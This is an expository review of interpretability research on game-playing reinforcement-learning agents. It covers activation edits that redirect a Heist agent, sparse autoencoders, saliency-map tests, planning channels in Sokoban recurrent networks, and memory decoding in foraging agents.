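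If the strength of an activation determines which object the network pursues, then adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. To test this, the student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm, and tried a range of numbers. Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. With 4.8 added throughout conv4a, it took the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of runs, the highest rate for any negative number in that layer. The agent could still navigate. Steering vectors of the kind that worked on the maze agent were much less effective.

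These edits can steer the agent, but it is hard to know in advance which number will lead to which object. Adding 0.30 in conv2a led the agent to the red key 75% of the time, but in conv4a, a later layer, reaching the key took a negative number. Editing later layers rarely led the agent to the gem, with best rates of 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a, compared with 50% in the first layer.

### What whole episodes revealed

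The student found a likely explanation by plotting each channel's average activation over a complete episode. The averages jumped upwards whenever the agent collected an object. In the feature maps from the same episode, the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit were strongly negative, and the area around an object rose to nearly zero once the agent collected it. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8.

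Anyone looking at a single frame would see a dark region but no sign that it was about to fade. According to the student, probes and SAEs identified which channels responded to which objects, but not how activation levels changed during the game. A plot of averages was enough to show that change.

The pattern explains part of the offset result. Raising every activation makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The pattern doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads to the red key. The student can only suggest some kind of wraparound.

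To test the explanation, the student set activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The maze stayed the same and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. It still avoided the edited arms when the student shuffled the objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

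This experiment is better evidence than the offsets because zero is within the normal range of these activations. The student calls the mechanism spatial gating, but describes the negative values both as marks on places worth visiting and as suppression of later objectives. The experiment fits the idea of marks better, since removing suppression should attract the agent rather than keep it away. A less specific explanation is that setting a region to zero erases whatever those channels encode about it, and an agent with ordinary object detectors might also avoid an arm that appeared empty.

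The student also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the current target and the direction the agent should move. The fully connected layers, labelled fc, combine activations from all positions and no longer form a grid.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
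| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The student interprets this as two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The decline in the first row supports half of this interpretation. The second row's support is less clear, because direction was already almost as readable in conv3a (63.6%) as at its peak (67.3%).

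The results for the first and last layers are odd. The last layer outputs the action probabilities, so direction should be easy to read there. In the first layer, five individual channels detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five detect red keys and three detect the gem. A probe on the whole layer receives all of those channels, so its failure may be due to the probe and not to missing information. These channels also limit the main finding, because they show that the Heist network does have dedicated object detectors in its first layer, before it combines them into shared channels.

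These results all come from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single snapshot of its training. The gating pattern also appeared in other snapshots, but the roles of individual channels changed. The student also warns that the offsets push activations outside their normal range, so the agent may change its target through a mechanism it never uses in ordinary play.

### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

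A simpler explanation for the shared channels in Heist might be that each one mixes several features, which an SAE is meant to separate. The student trained five SAEs on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the SAE's output replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a, so the SAEs had not lost anything important.

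The SAE features revealed no additional structure either. The student set single features to chosen values at one location in a maze with all four objects, and recorded which object the agent pursued. Setting the same feature to different values could redirect the agent to different objects, as with the original channels. Most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they are weak evidence about ordinary play. The result also doesn't quite rule out a mixture, because an SAE treats a feature as a direction whose strength can vary, and its training gives little incentive to split "weak" and "strong" along the same direction into two features.

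SAEs have also given mixed results on Ms. Pacman. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 small agents on the game and one SAE on each. Between 70% and 85% of the 2,048 features in each SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in 2,500 games. Earlier work on language models had found only 10–50%, even though it also counted features that hardly ever activate. Many of the live features made sense, including one that was most active when the player left the bottom right corner with a power-up. Another had two unrelated meanings, although the SAE had plenty of unused features to separate them.

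A more favourable result comes from an agent that receives symbols instead of a picture. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that sorts nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move, and the agent has to work out which of two rules applies. It learned first by imitating a program's moves and then by reinforcement learning. One sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under one rule and wrong under the other, and it succeeded about half the time, so the feature seems to track a first guess.

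For each shape and each bucket, Tan and colleagues also selected the features that were right at least 80% of the time when active. On average, these covered 89% of the decisions involving that shape or bucket. The features selected for buckets covered all such decisions, but when at least one of a bucket's selected features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. The SAE's training also included an extra term, which the Heist SAEs seem to have lacked, that favoured features from which the agent's choice could be predicted. Features for the chosen bucket are partly a product of that term. The team did not test whether editing features changed the agent's moves.

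On much larger robot policies, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that SAE features will be cleanly separated.

### Does varied training make a network readable?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues noticed that only the third of the five convolutional layers in their CoinRun agent was easy to interpret. That layer detects objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. CoinRun randomises its levels by rearranging objects, while its visual patterns and rules hardly vary. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level.

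The argument for the "only if" half is that an agent trained on the same few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need to develop general features such as "buzzsaw". The "if" half is looser because a feature must also be useful for the task. Hilton and colleagues expect it to hold often in practice, but not always.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the critic's estimate of success made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the two agents' average result on new levels and the average of the four sets of judgements.

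| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The agents trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each level lasts, and their features focused on irrelevant background objects.

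The trend is strong, but the measurements are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the critic's output, which rises more smoothly when the agent has memorised the level. The team stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

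Another of their experiments suggests that it needs refining. They tried to generate pictures that would strongly activate a chosen channel, which works well on image classifiers, but got featureless clouds of colour. Training on a version of the game with randomly generated object images did not help. They think CoinRun takes so little visual skill that an agent can get by on small configurations of pixels, however varied the images are. Diversity may therefore matter only where the task requires the network to deal with it.

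Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve also helped, because it concentrated the object features in one layer. They would otherwise have been spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features. Even so, the network must have ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw feature that the team found. After the team edited the network to ignore that feature, the agent died on buzzsaws in 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died on them in 32.2% of levels.

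Later work on Procgen agents provides only indirect evidence about the hypothesis, because neither Trim and Grayston nor the Heist student varied the number of training levels. The Heist agent, whose design was based on the CoinRun network, trained on unlimited levels, yet its later layers had no dedicated channel for each target. This result is still consistent with the hypothesis, because the keys always came in the same order. The network never had to represent "the next target is red" separately from "two keys are already gone", and the hypothesis predicts unreadable features at that level of abstraction. Training an agent on Heist with a random key order would test the hypothesis directly.

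### Saliency maps suggest explanations but don't test them

When feature maps are hard to read, researchers can use saliency maps, which are drawn on the game picture itself. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps to explain game-playing agents. In every claim, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

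Atrey and colleagues therefore restated such explanations as falsifiable claims of the form "object X is salient, so the agent has learned representation Y, which leads to behaviour Z". They then changed the state of the game and checked whether the saliency changed as the explanation required. Altering pixels instead can produce images that the game would never show. They ran three tests on two Atari games, each with three kinds of saliency map.

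In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, but it has not learned to do so in general. If it had, moving the bricks sideways should have moved the highlight along with the tunnel. Instead, the highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some places.

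The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to decide where to go next. The researchers reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score mattered, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. The change in saliency was only weakly correlated with the change in reward (correlations of 0.04 to 0.27).

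The saliency of enemies also depended little on their distance from the player, although closer enemies had looked more salient to the researchers. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish them. They tested only two games and one training method, but their approach applies to any agent whose environment researchers can edit.

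In one maze that Trim and Grayston studied, the mouse set off for the top right corner although the cheese lay in the opposite direction. They describe the saliency near the cheese as high and, a few sentences later, as minimal. From this saliency map, they suggested that the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese. If so, the mouse should turn towards the cheese once it reaches the corner. When they placed it there, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%.

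## What changes when the agent has a recurrent memory?

Trim and Grayston could test their idea by placing the mouse in the corner because the maze network has no memory, so it made no difference how the mouse got there. It does make a difference to a recurrent policy, which computes its internal state $h_t$ at each step from the current observation $x_t$ and the previous state:

$$
h_t=F(x_t,h_{t-1}).
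$$

The agent's action depends on its recurrent state $h_t$, so two identical observations can lead to different actions. The cause of an action may be something the agent observed many steps earlier, which feature maps or a saliency map for a single frame won't reveal.

Recurrent memory also makes the effects of edits harder to predict. In the maze agent, an edit affects one action and then disappears unless the researcher repeats it. In a recurrent network, it also carries over into later states. Suppose the memory is a single number that follows $h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+x_t$. If a researcher adds 1 to it, the extra amount after $k$ steps is $a^k$. After ten steps, that is 0.11 if $a=0.8$ and 6.2 if $a=1.2$. Real networks have many interacting numbers and can overwrite an edit when the next observation arrives, so researchers have to measure how long an edit lasts.

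### Sokoban and the DRC network

The most detailed accounts of a recurrent agent come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. A memory lets the agent work on a solution over several steps. The agent doesn't need one to keep track of things out of sight, because it sees the whole board at every step.

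The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. An LSTM is a recurrent layer that stores numbers and uses gates, which are learned multipliers, to control what it keeps, adds and outputs:

$$
c\leftarrow f\odot c+i\odot j,\qquad h=o\odot\tanh(c).
$$

Here $c$ is the stored cell state, $h$ is the layer's output, and $\odot$ multiplies two sets of numbers entry by entry. The gate $f$ sets how much of the old content stays, $i$ and $j$ determine what is added, and $o$ controls the output. In a ConvLSTM, convolutions with 3 by 3 filters compute the gates, and both $c$ and $h$ are stacks of feature maps. In the Sokoban agent, each stack has 32 maps, and each map has 8 by 8 activations, one for each square of the board.

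The agent has three of these layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. After the third tick, a final set of layers turns that output into an action.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. It is "model-free", which means nobody gave it a model of the game's rules or a search algorithm. Even so, it solves more of the difficult levels if researchers force it to stand still for a few steps first. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, but a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore call it planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting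 their consequences, and acts on them.

### Reading the plan square by square

They first guessed what a plan might consist of and probed for it. They chose two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They took the correct labels from what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so a successful probe predicts behaviour that may be dozens of moves away.

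Because the cell state has the same layout as the board, a probe for a square needs only the 32 activations at that position. The probe has 160 parameters, too few to compute much itself. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board as the agent receives it. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it identifies. They averaged F1 over the five labels so that "never", the correct label for most squares, would not dominate the result.

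| What the probe receives | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| One position in layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One position in layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One position in layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 by 3 positions in layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring positions greatly improves the probes on the board but only slightly improves the probes on the network. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square at that square's own position.

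The researchers also tested whether the agent represents its plan as a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". They gave each probe a layer's entire cell state, which took 10,240 parameters, but these probes did only slightly better than probes on the board. The agent apparently stores its plan by location on the board rather than by time step.

### Watching the plan form, then changing it

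The second step is to draw the probe's predictions as arrows on the board after each tick. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes that tend to disappear in later ticks. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box through a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's access to another box. Within a few ticks, they changed to a longer route that worked.

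The researchers built these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples illustrate the process without showing how common it is. In a more general measurement over 1,000 episodes, the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. During this time, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

The third step is to edit the plan. A trained probe contains one vector $w_k$ for each label $k$, and adding it to the cell state at position $(x,y)$ should make the network treat that square as having the label:

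$$
g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.
$$

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. In each level, they used vectors from trained probes to mark squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with an arrow. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. The control edits used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

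| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits work, and they change behaviour over a whole episode, not just the next move. The random-vector control is noisier than its averages suggest. For the agent's route, the success rates of different random vectors had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some must have worked quite often. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probes decoded box pushes best from layer 2, whereas edits to the box's route worked best in layer 3.

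The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step and kept the arrow in place until the agent or box had passed it. The network updates its plan from the visible board at every tick, so a single edit might not have lasted long.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues also tried the procedure on three other Sokoban agents. One had a single layer and nine ticks per move, and solved 84.9% of new levels. The researchers could read and edit its plan in much the same way. Another had nine layers and one tick per move, which makes it closer to an ordinary recurrent network, and solved 94.2%. In this agent, the probes found box pushes only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's steps only in layers 8 and 9. The researchers had to multiply the vectors by four before the edits worked. Edits to the box's route were much more successful in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes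 were slightly more accurate in layer 8.

The last of the three was a network of 24 convolutional blocks with no memory. Its plan improved from block to block instead of from tick to tick. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth, but edits to both were very successful in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. In these agents, edits to a plan often work best somewhere other than where probes read it most accurately.

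The results from a second game were weaker. In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's next step onto each square performed poorly. After some experimentation, the researchers got better results by limiting the probe to the next 16 steps, although the scores remained fairly low. They suspect that this agent plans towards a nearby target, such as a pill, and often changes its plan. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps only approximates what the network stores. They describe these results as very preliminary and report no edits.

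### Path channels

Probes show that a plan can be extracted from the memory, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC agent with three layers and three ticks, trained for 2 billion steps on pictures of the board. They examined all 96 channels of its hidden state ($h$ in the equations above) and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box down" channel, for instance, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed down. The activations are often shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers corrected for this before reading them.

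They call these path channels. Twenty describe how boxes move, 10 describe how the agent moves, and 29 combine several directions. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box has to cross a square to the right and a second box must later cross it downwards, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then moves to a short-term one.

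To test whether the plan is kept in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current observation and the other channels. After this ablation, the channel can still respond to the board but can't carry anything over from earlier steps. Ablating all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%.

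They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and edits to the agent channels in 53.2%, while edits based on probes succeeded in 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively. According to the researchers, the probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the agent channels succeed less often than edits to the box channels partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to four channels that hold the next action succeeded in 99.7% of cases, which is less surprising because those channels feed the final layers that output the action.

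### One small board, step by step

Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could examine the filters, or kernels, that connect those channels. The following board is a simplified example with invented numbers. A box is in the top left corner, T is the target, # is a wall, and the agent can walk beyond the top and left edges. An arrow on a square means the channel for a push in that direction is active there.

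$$
\underset{\text{start}}{\begin{pmatrix}\downarrow\rightarrow&\cdot&\#\\\cdot&\#&\#\\\cdot&\rightarrow&T\end{pmatrix}}
\qquad
\underset{\text{after extension}}{\begin{pmatrix}\downarrow\rightarrow&\rightarrow&\#\\\downarrow&\#&\#\\\rightarrow&\rightarrow&T\end{pmatrix}}
\qquad
\underset{\text{after pruning}}{\begin{pmatrix}\downarrow&\cdot&\#\\\downarrow&\#&\#\\\rightarrow&\rightarrow&T\end{pmatrix}}
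$$

1. **Start.** Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate "right" on the square to the left of the target, because a push from there would complete the level.
2. **Extension.** Plan extension kernels copy each arrow to the next square. Working forward from the box, they add a second "down" below it and a second "right" beside it. Working backward from the target, they add a "right" in the bottom left corner. A box pushed down twice would now arrive on a square that already has an arrow leading to the target, so the two halves of the route have met. Separate, weaker kernels handle turns, which is why plans tend to go straight until something is in the way.
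3. **Pruning.** The upper route runs into a wall, which produces a negative value in the "right" channel. The same extension kernels carry this value back along the route. Suppose that "right" is at 0.6 on both squares, the wall is at −1, and the kernel passes on 80% of a value. The middle square drops to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and then the box's square drops to 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44.
4. **Choice.** On the box's square, "down" is still at 0.6. Other kernels make the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. If each loses half of the other's value, "down" and "right" go to 0.38 and 0.14 after one pass, and to 0.31 and −0.05 after two. Only "down" remains, and the plan is down, down, right, right.

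Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by altering the network. On a board with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one within a few steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. On a larger board with a dead end, they turned the negative values near a wall into positive ones, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this second test on cases from 512 levels where a negative value next to a planned square seemed to have weakened that square. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions.

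If the network settles on whichever route connects first, it should prefer short routes only because they usually take fewer passes to complete, and it should choose a longer route when that one connects first. To test this, the researchers gave the network a starting memory with two unfinished routes, each two squares short of the target. It chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one, because the longer route reached the target with a stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

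On boards much larger than those used in training, plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 made the plans last longer and let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. This is the same trade-off as in the single-number memory, where a small change in $a$ determines whether an edit dies out or grows.

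### How much of the network this explains

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label, and the labels of the rest are approximate. When the researchers predicted activations from the visible objects and the agent's future moves, the correlation with the real values was 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions. They regard these as lower bounds, because simple yes-or-no predictors can't capture rejected plans or gradual changes. The account also doesn't predict when the agent will push one box, switch to another and then return to the first. Moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

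The main structures reappear when the network is retrained. Taufeeque and colleagues applied an automatic labelling method to four more networks, trained from different random starting points, and found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. All four had similar extension kernels. This is good evidence for transfer between training runs, although every run used the same design and game.

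The researchers go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They also point to a harmless mismatch with its training. The reward penalizes every step, but the activations along a route don't reflect its length. Neither Sokoban study gave the agent an ambiguous goal, for instance by always putting the targets on one side, so they didn't test whether path channels would reveal a misgeneralized goal before the agent acts on it.

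### A memory shaped like the board

The Sokoban results show that these methods can work on an agent with recurrent memory. But the DRC's memory is unusual because it consists of maps of the board. The designers chose filters and padding that keep every layer at 8 by 8, so the memory has the same spatial alignment that made the maze agent's channels readable.

Almost every step of the analysis relies on the network's activations being laid out as maps of the board. The small probes work because a square's information is stored at its own position. The edits work because the researchers can write "never" onto a particular square. The extension kernels make sense because a shift of one position in the network is a shift of one square on the board. Without this layout, a kernel that moves an activation one place to the right has no obvious meaning.

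Many recurrent agents instead store their memory as a vector, a list of numbers in which neighbouring entries don't represent neighbouring places. Bush and colleagues think their general procedure could apply to any model-free agent. But they consider it unlikely that some of these agents, such as those that control simulated bodies with fully connected layers, tie information to single positions. Researchers would then have to probe a whole layer at once and form a new hypothesis about what a plan consists of. Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that an LSTM whose memory isn't arranged as a map may learn a different algorithm.

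### Foraging with an ordinary memory

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with this more ordinary kind of memory. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find water to drink and cows to eat, sleep, and avoid predators. Food becomes scarce where the agent has been eating, so it must leave and come back later. Each episode takes place in a new arena. The reward depends on how many of the agent's health, food, water and energy levels are above half their maximum.

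The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that holds 512 numbers. It has no maps to look at, so the researchers started with the agent's behaviour, as people who study animals do, and then looked for traces of that behaviour in the network.

Agents without memory got stuck moving around small areas and died much sooner than agents with it. Agents with memory began each episode by making loops out from the starting point and back, which gradually covered most of the arena. They then travelled more directly between places where they had found food. The paper compares this behaviour with the search paths of ants and bees. The reward did not specifically encourage exploration, and a graph of average reward would not have shown the pattern.

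To find out how the agents chose where to return, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 choices by five agents, the same type of analysis that Mini and colleagues used for the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen many cows. They also avoided places where they had met predators, but less strongly. These preferences are statistically clear but leave most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of fit) of 0.12, so they describe the agents' tendencies much better than they predict any single choice.

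The researchers then trained linear decoders, which are probes that output numbers instead of classes, to read the agent's position from its memory:

$$
\hat Y_{t+\Delta t}=A h_t+b,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{2\times 512}.
$$

Here $\hat Y_{t+\Delta t}$ is the predicted position $\Delta t$ steps into the future, or into the past if $\Delta t$ is negative. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of every episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders predicted positions relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but not positions relative to the agent's own body. A single decoder worked across many arenas, probably because all arenas have the same size and orientation.

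The paper interprets the result for future positions as a sign of planning, but the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban. The agent can't get far in 50 steps and spends about a quarter of its time asleep, so its current position and usual habits are already good predictors of where it will be. The paper compares the decoders with a baseline based on average movement, but not with one that uses the agent's current position and habits. It also reports no edits to the memory, so it is unclear whether writing in a different future position would send the agent there.

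There is another complication. The main agents had an extra training objective, which was to output their own position relative to the start:

$$
L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\|\hat p_t-p_t\|_2^2\big],
$$

where $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat p_t$ the agent's estimate. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance. The readable position in the memory is therefore largely something that the researchers trained into it, unlike the path channels, which arose from training on the game alone.

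The agents without the objective did worse in large arenas than the agents with it, but they moved around in much the same way and did not behave like the agents without memory. Their memory presumably still held useful information that the linear decoders couldn't find. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a vector memory is empty.

Removing 90% of the recurrent connections during training also made the memory easier to read. Positions became somewhat easier to decode, and the units that helped predict past positions separated from those that helped predict future ones, especially over longer periods. The removal did not harm the performance of the full-sized network.

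### Do the foraging methods work on other recurrent networks?

In an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute with the same title as the paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the approach "transfers readily to other recurrent architectures", but the article gives no results to support this. The paper compares only versions of one basic design: without memory, with a smaller memory, with fewer connections, without the position objective, and with a narrower field of view. It lists the lack of other designs as a limitation. The researchers left them out because adding them to the environment with full recording would have taken considerable work.

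The claim is plausible at the first level of transfer, because the only requirement the article gives is an internal state that changes over time. Meeting that requirement doesn't establish that the same loops, preferences and readable positions would appear in a different kind of recurrent network, and the article leaves the application to transformers for future work.

*Unraveling The Hidden Dynamical Structure In Recurrent Neural Policies* reports stable cycles in the hidden states of recurrent policies across a range of training methods, network designs and tasks. These cycles resemble limit cycles, which are loops that a system returns to after a small disturbance. Researchers can look for them even when the memory isn't arranged like a map, because the pattern is in how the memory's numbers change together over time. If an agent's memory follows such a loop, a small one-off edit meant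 to steer the agent may fade, even when the researcher has changed the right numbers.

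## How are agents analysed when their input is not an image?

The foraging agent's memory is a list of 512 numbers, and researchers found positions encoded in it only because they had decided to look for them. Any agent that receives measurements, symbols or text instead of a picture presents the same difficulty. Someone could scroll through the maze agent's 128 feature maps and notice a bright spot that nobody had predicted, but a list of joint angles gives them nothing similar to look at. The researcher has to choose a property in advance and probe for it, or train an SAE and then work out what its features mean.

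### From channels to tokens

Many of these agents are transformers, which receive their input as a sequence of tokens. A token might be a word, a square of a board or a whole set of measurements. For each token, the transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately.

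If $r_i$ is the running state of token $i$, an attention head updates it by

$$
r_i\leftarrow r_i+\sum_j A_{ij}\,W r_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j).
$$

The head computes a query $q_i$ from the token that receives information and a key $k_j$ from each token that might supply it. The softmax turns the query-key match scores into weights that add up to 1, and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies. Suppose an agent's input includes tokens for a door, the key it is carrying and a wall. If the door's query matches the key token with a score of 2.2 and the wall token with a score of 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The door's running state now contains information about the key, which later layers can use to determine whether the agent walks up to the door.

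Researchers can plot the attention weights $A_{ij}$ to see which tokens a head draws on. These plots are the closest equivalent to a feature map. A large weight doesn't show that the copied information mattered, so researchers still need to test that by ablation or patching. Because every component adds to the same running state, they can also split the score for an action into a contribution from each component. If every token stands for a fixed thing in the environment, they know where to look for information about that thing, as they do with a spatially aligned channel.

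### A decision transformer on a symbolic grid

A decision transformer learns to predict actions from recorded rollouts. Each time step supplies three tokens: the total reward still to come in that rollout (the reward-to-go), the state, and the action. When a user enters a desired reward, the network outputs an action that tended to go with that reward in the recordings. The network is trained by imitation, even when the recordings come from an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

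One researcher analysed a small decision transformer from 2023 that plays Dynamic Obstacles, a grid game in which the agent earns up to 1 for reaching a green square and −1 for walking into a wall or a moving obstacle. The network was trained on recordings of an agent that was still learning the game, so they contain both good and bad play. It has one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs are the current state and the reward-to-go, which is the reward the agent should still collect. The state covers the 7 by 7 squares around the agent and gives three numbers for each square, which encode the object's type, colour and condition. The researcher removed the usual normalisation steps so that the contributions of the network's parts to each action's score would add up exactly.

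When the requested reward is 0.9, the agent moves towards the goal and avoids obstacles. At 0 it avoids everything, and at −1 it walks into obstacles. Ablating heads partly separates these behaviours. Without the first head, the agent enters the goal from above even at a requested reward of −1, and without the second it hits obstacles even at 0.9.

Some of the network's weights are simple enough to read directly. For the square in front of the agent, the state token increases the agent's preference for "forward" over "right" by about (0.27 × object code) − (0.742 × colour code).

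| Square in front | Object code | Colour code | Push towards "forward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

By itself, this part of the network avoids walls but not obstacles, so the agent also needs the second head. When the square ahead isn't empty and the requested reward is high, that head attends less to the reward-to-go token and more to the state. The information it copies from the state lowers the score for "forward".

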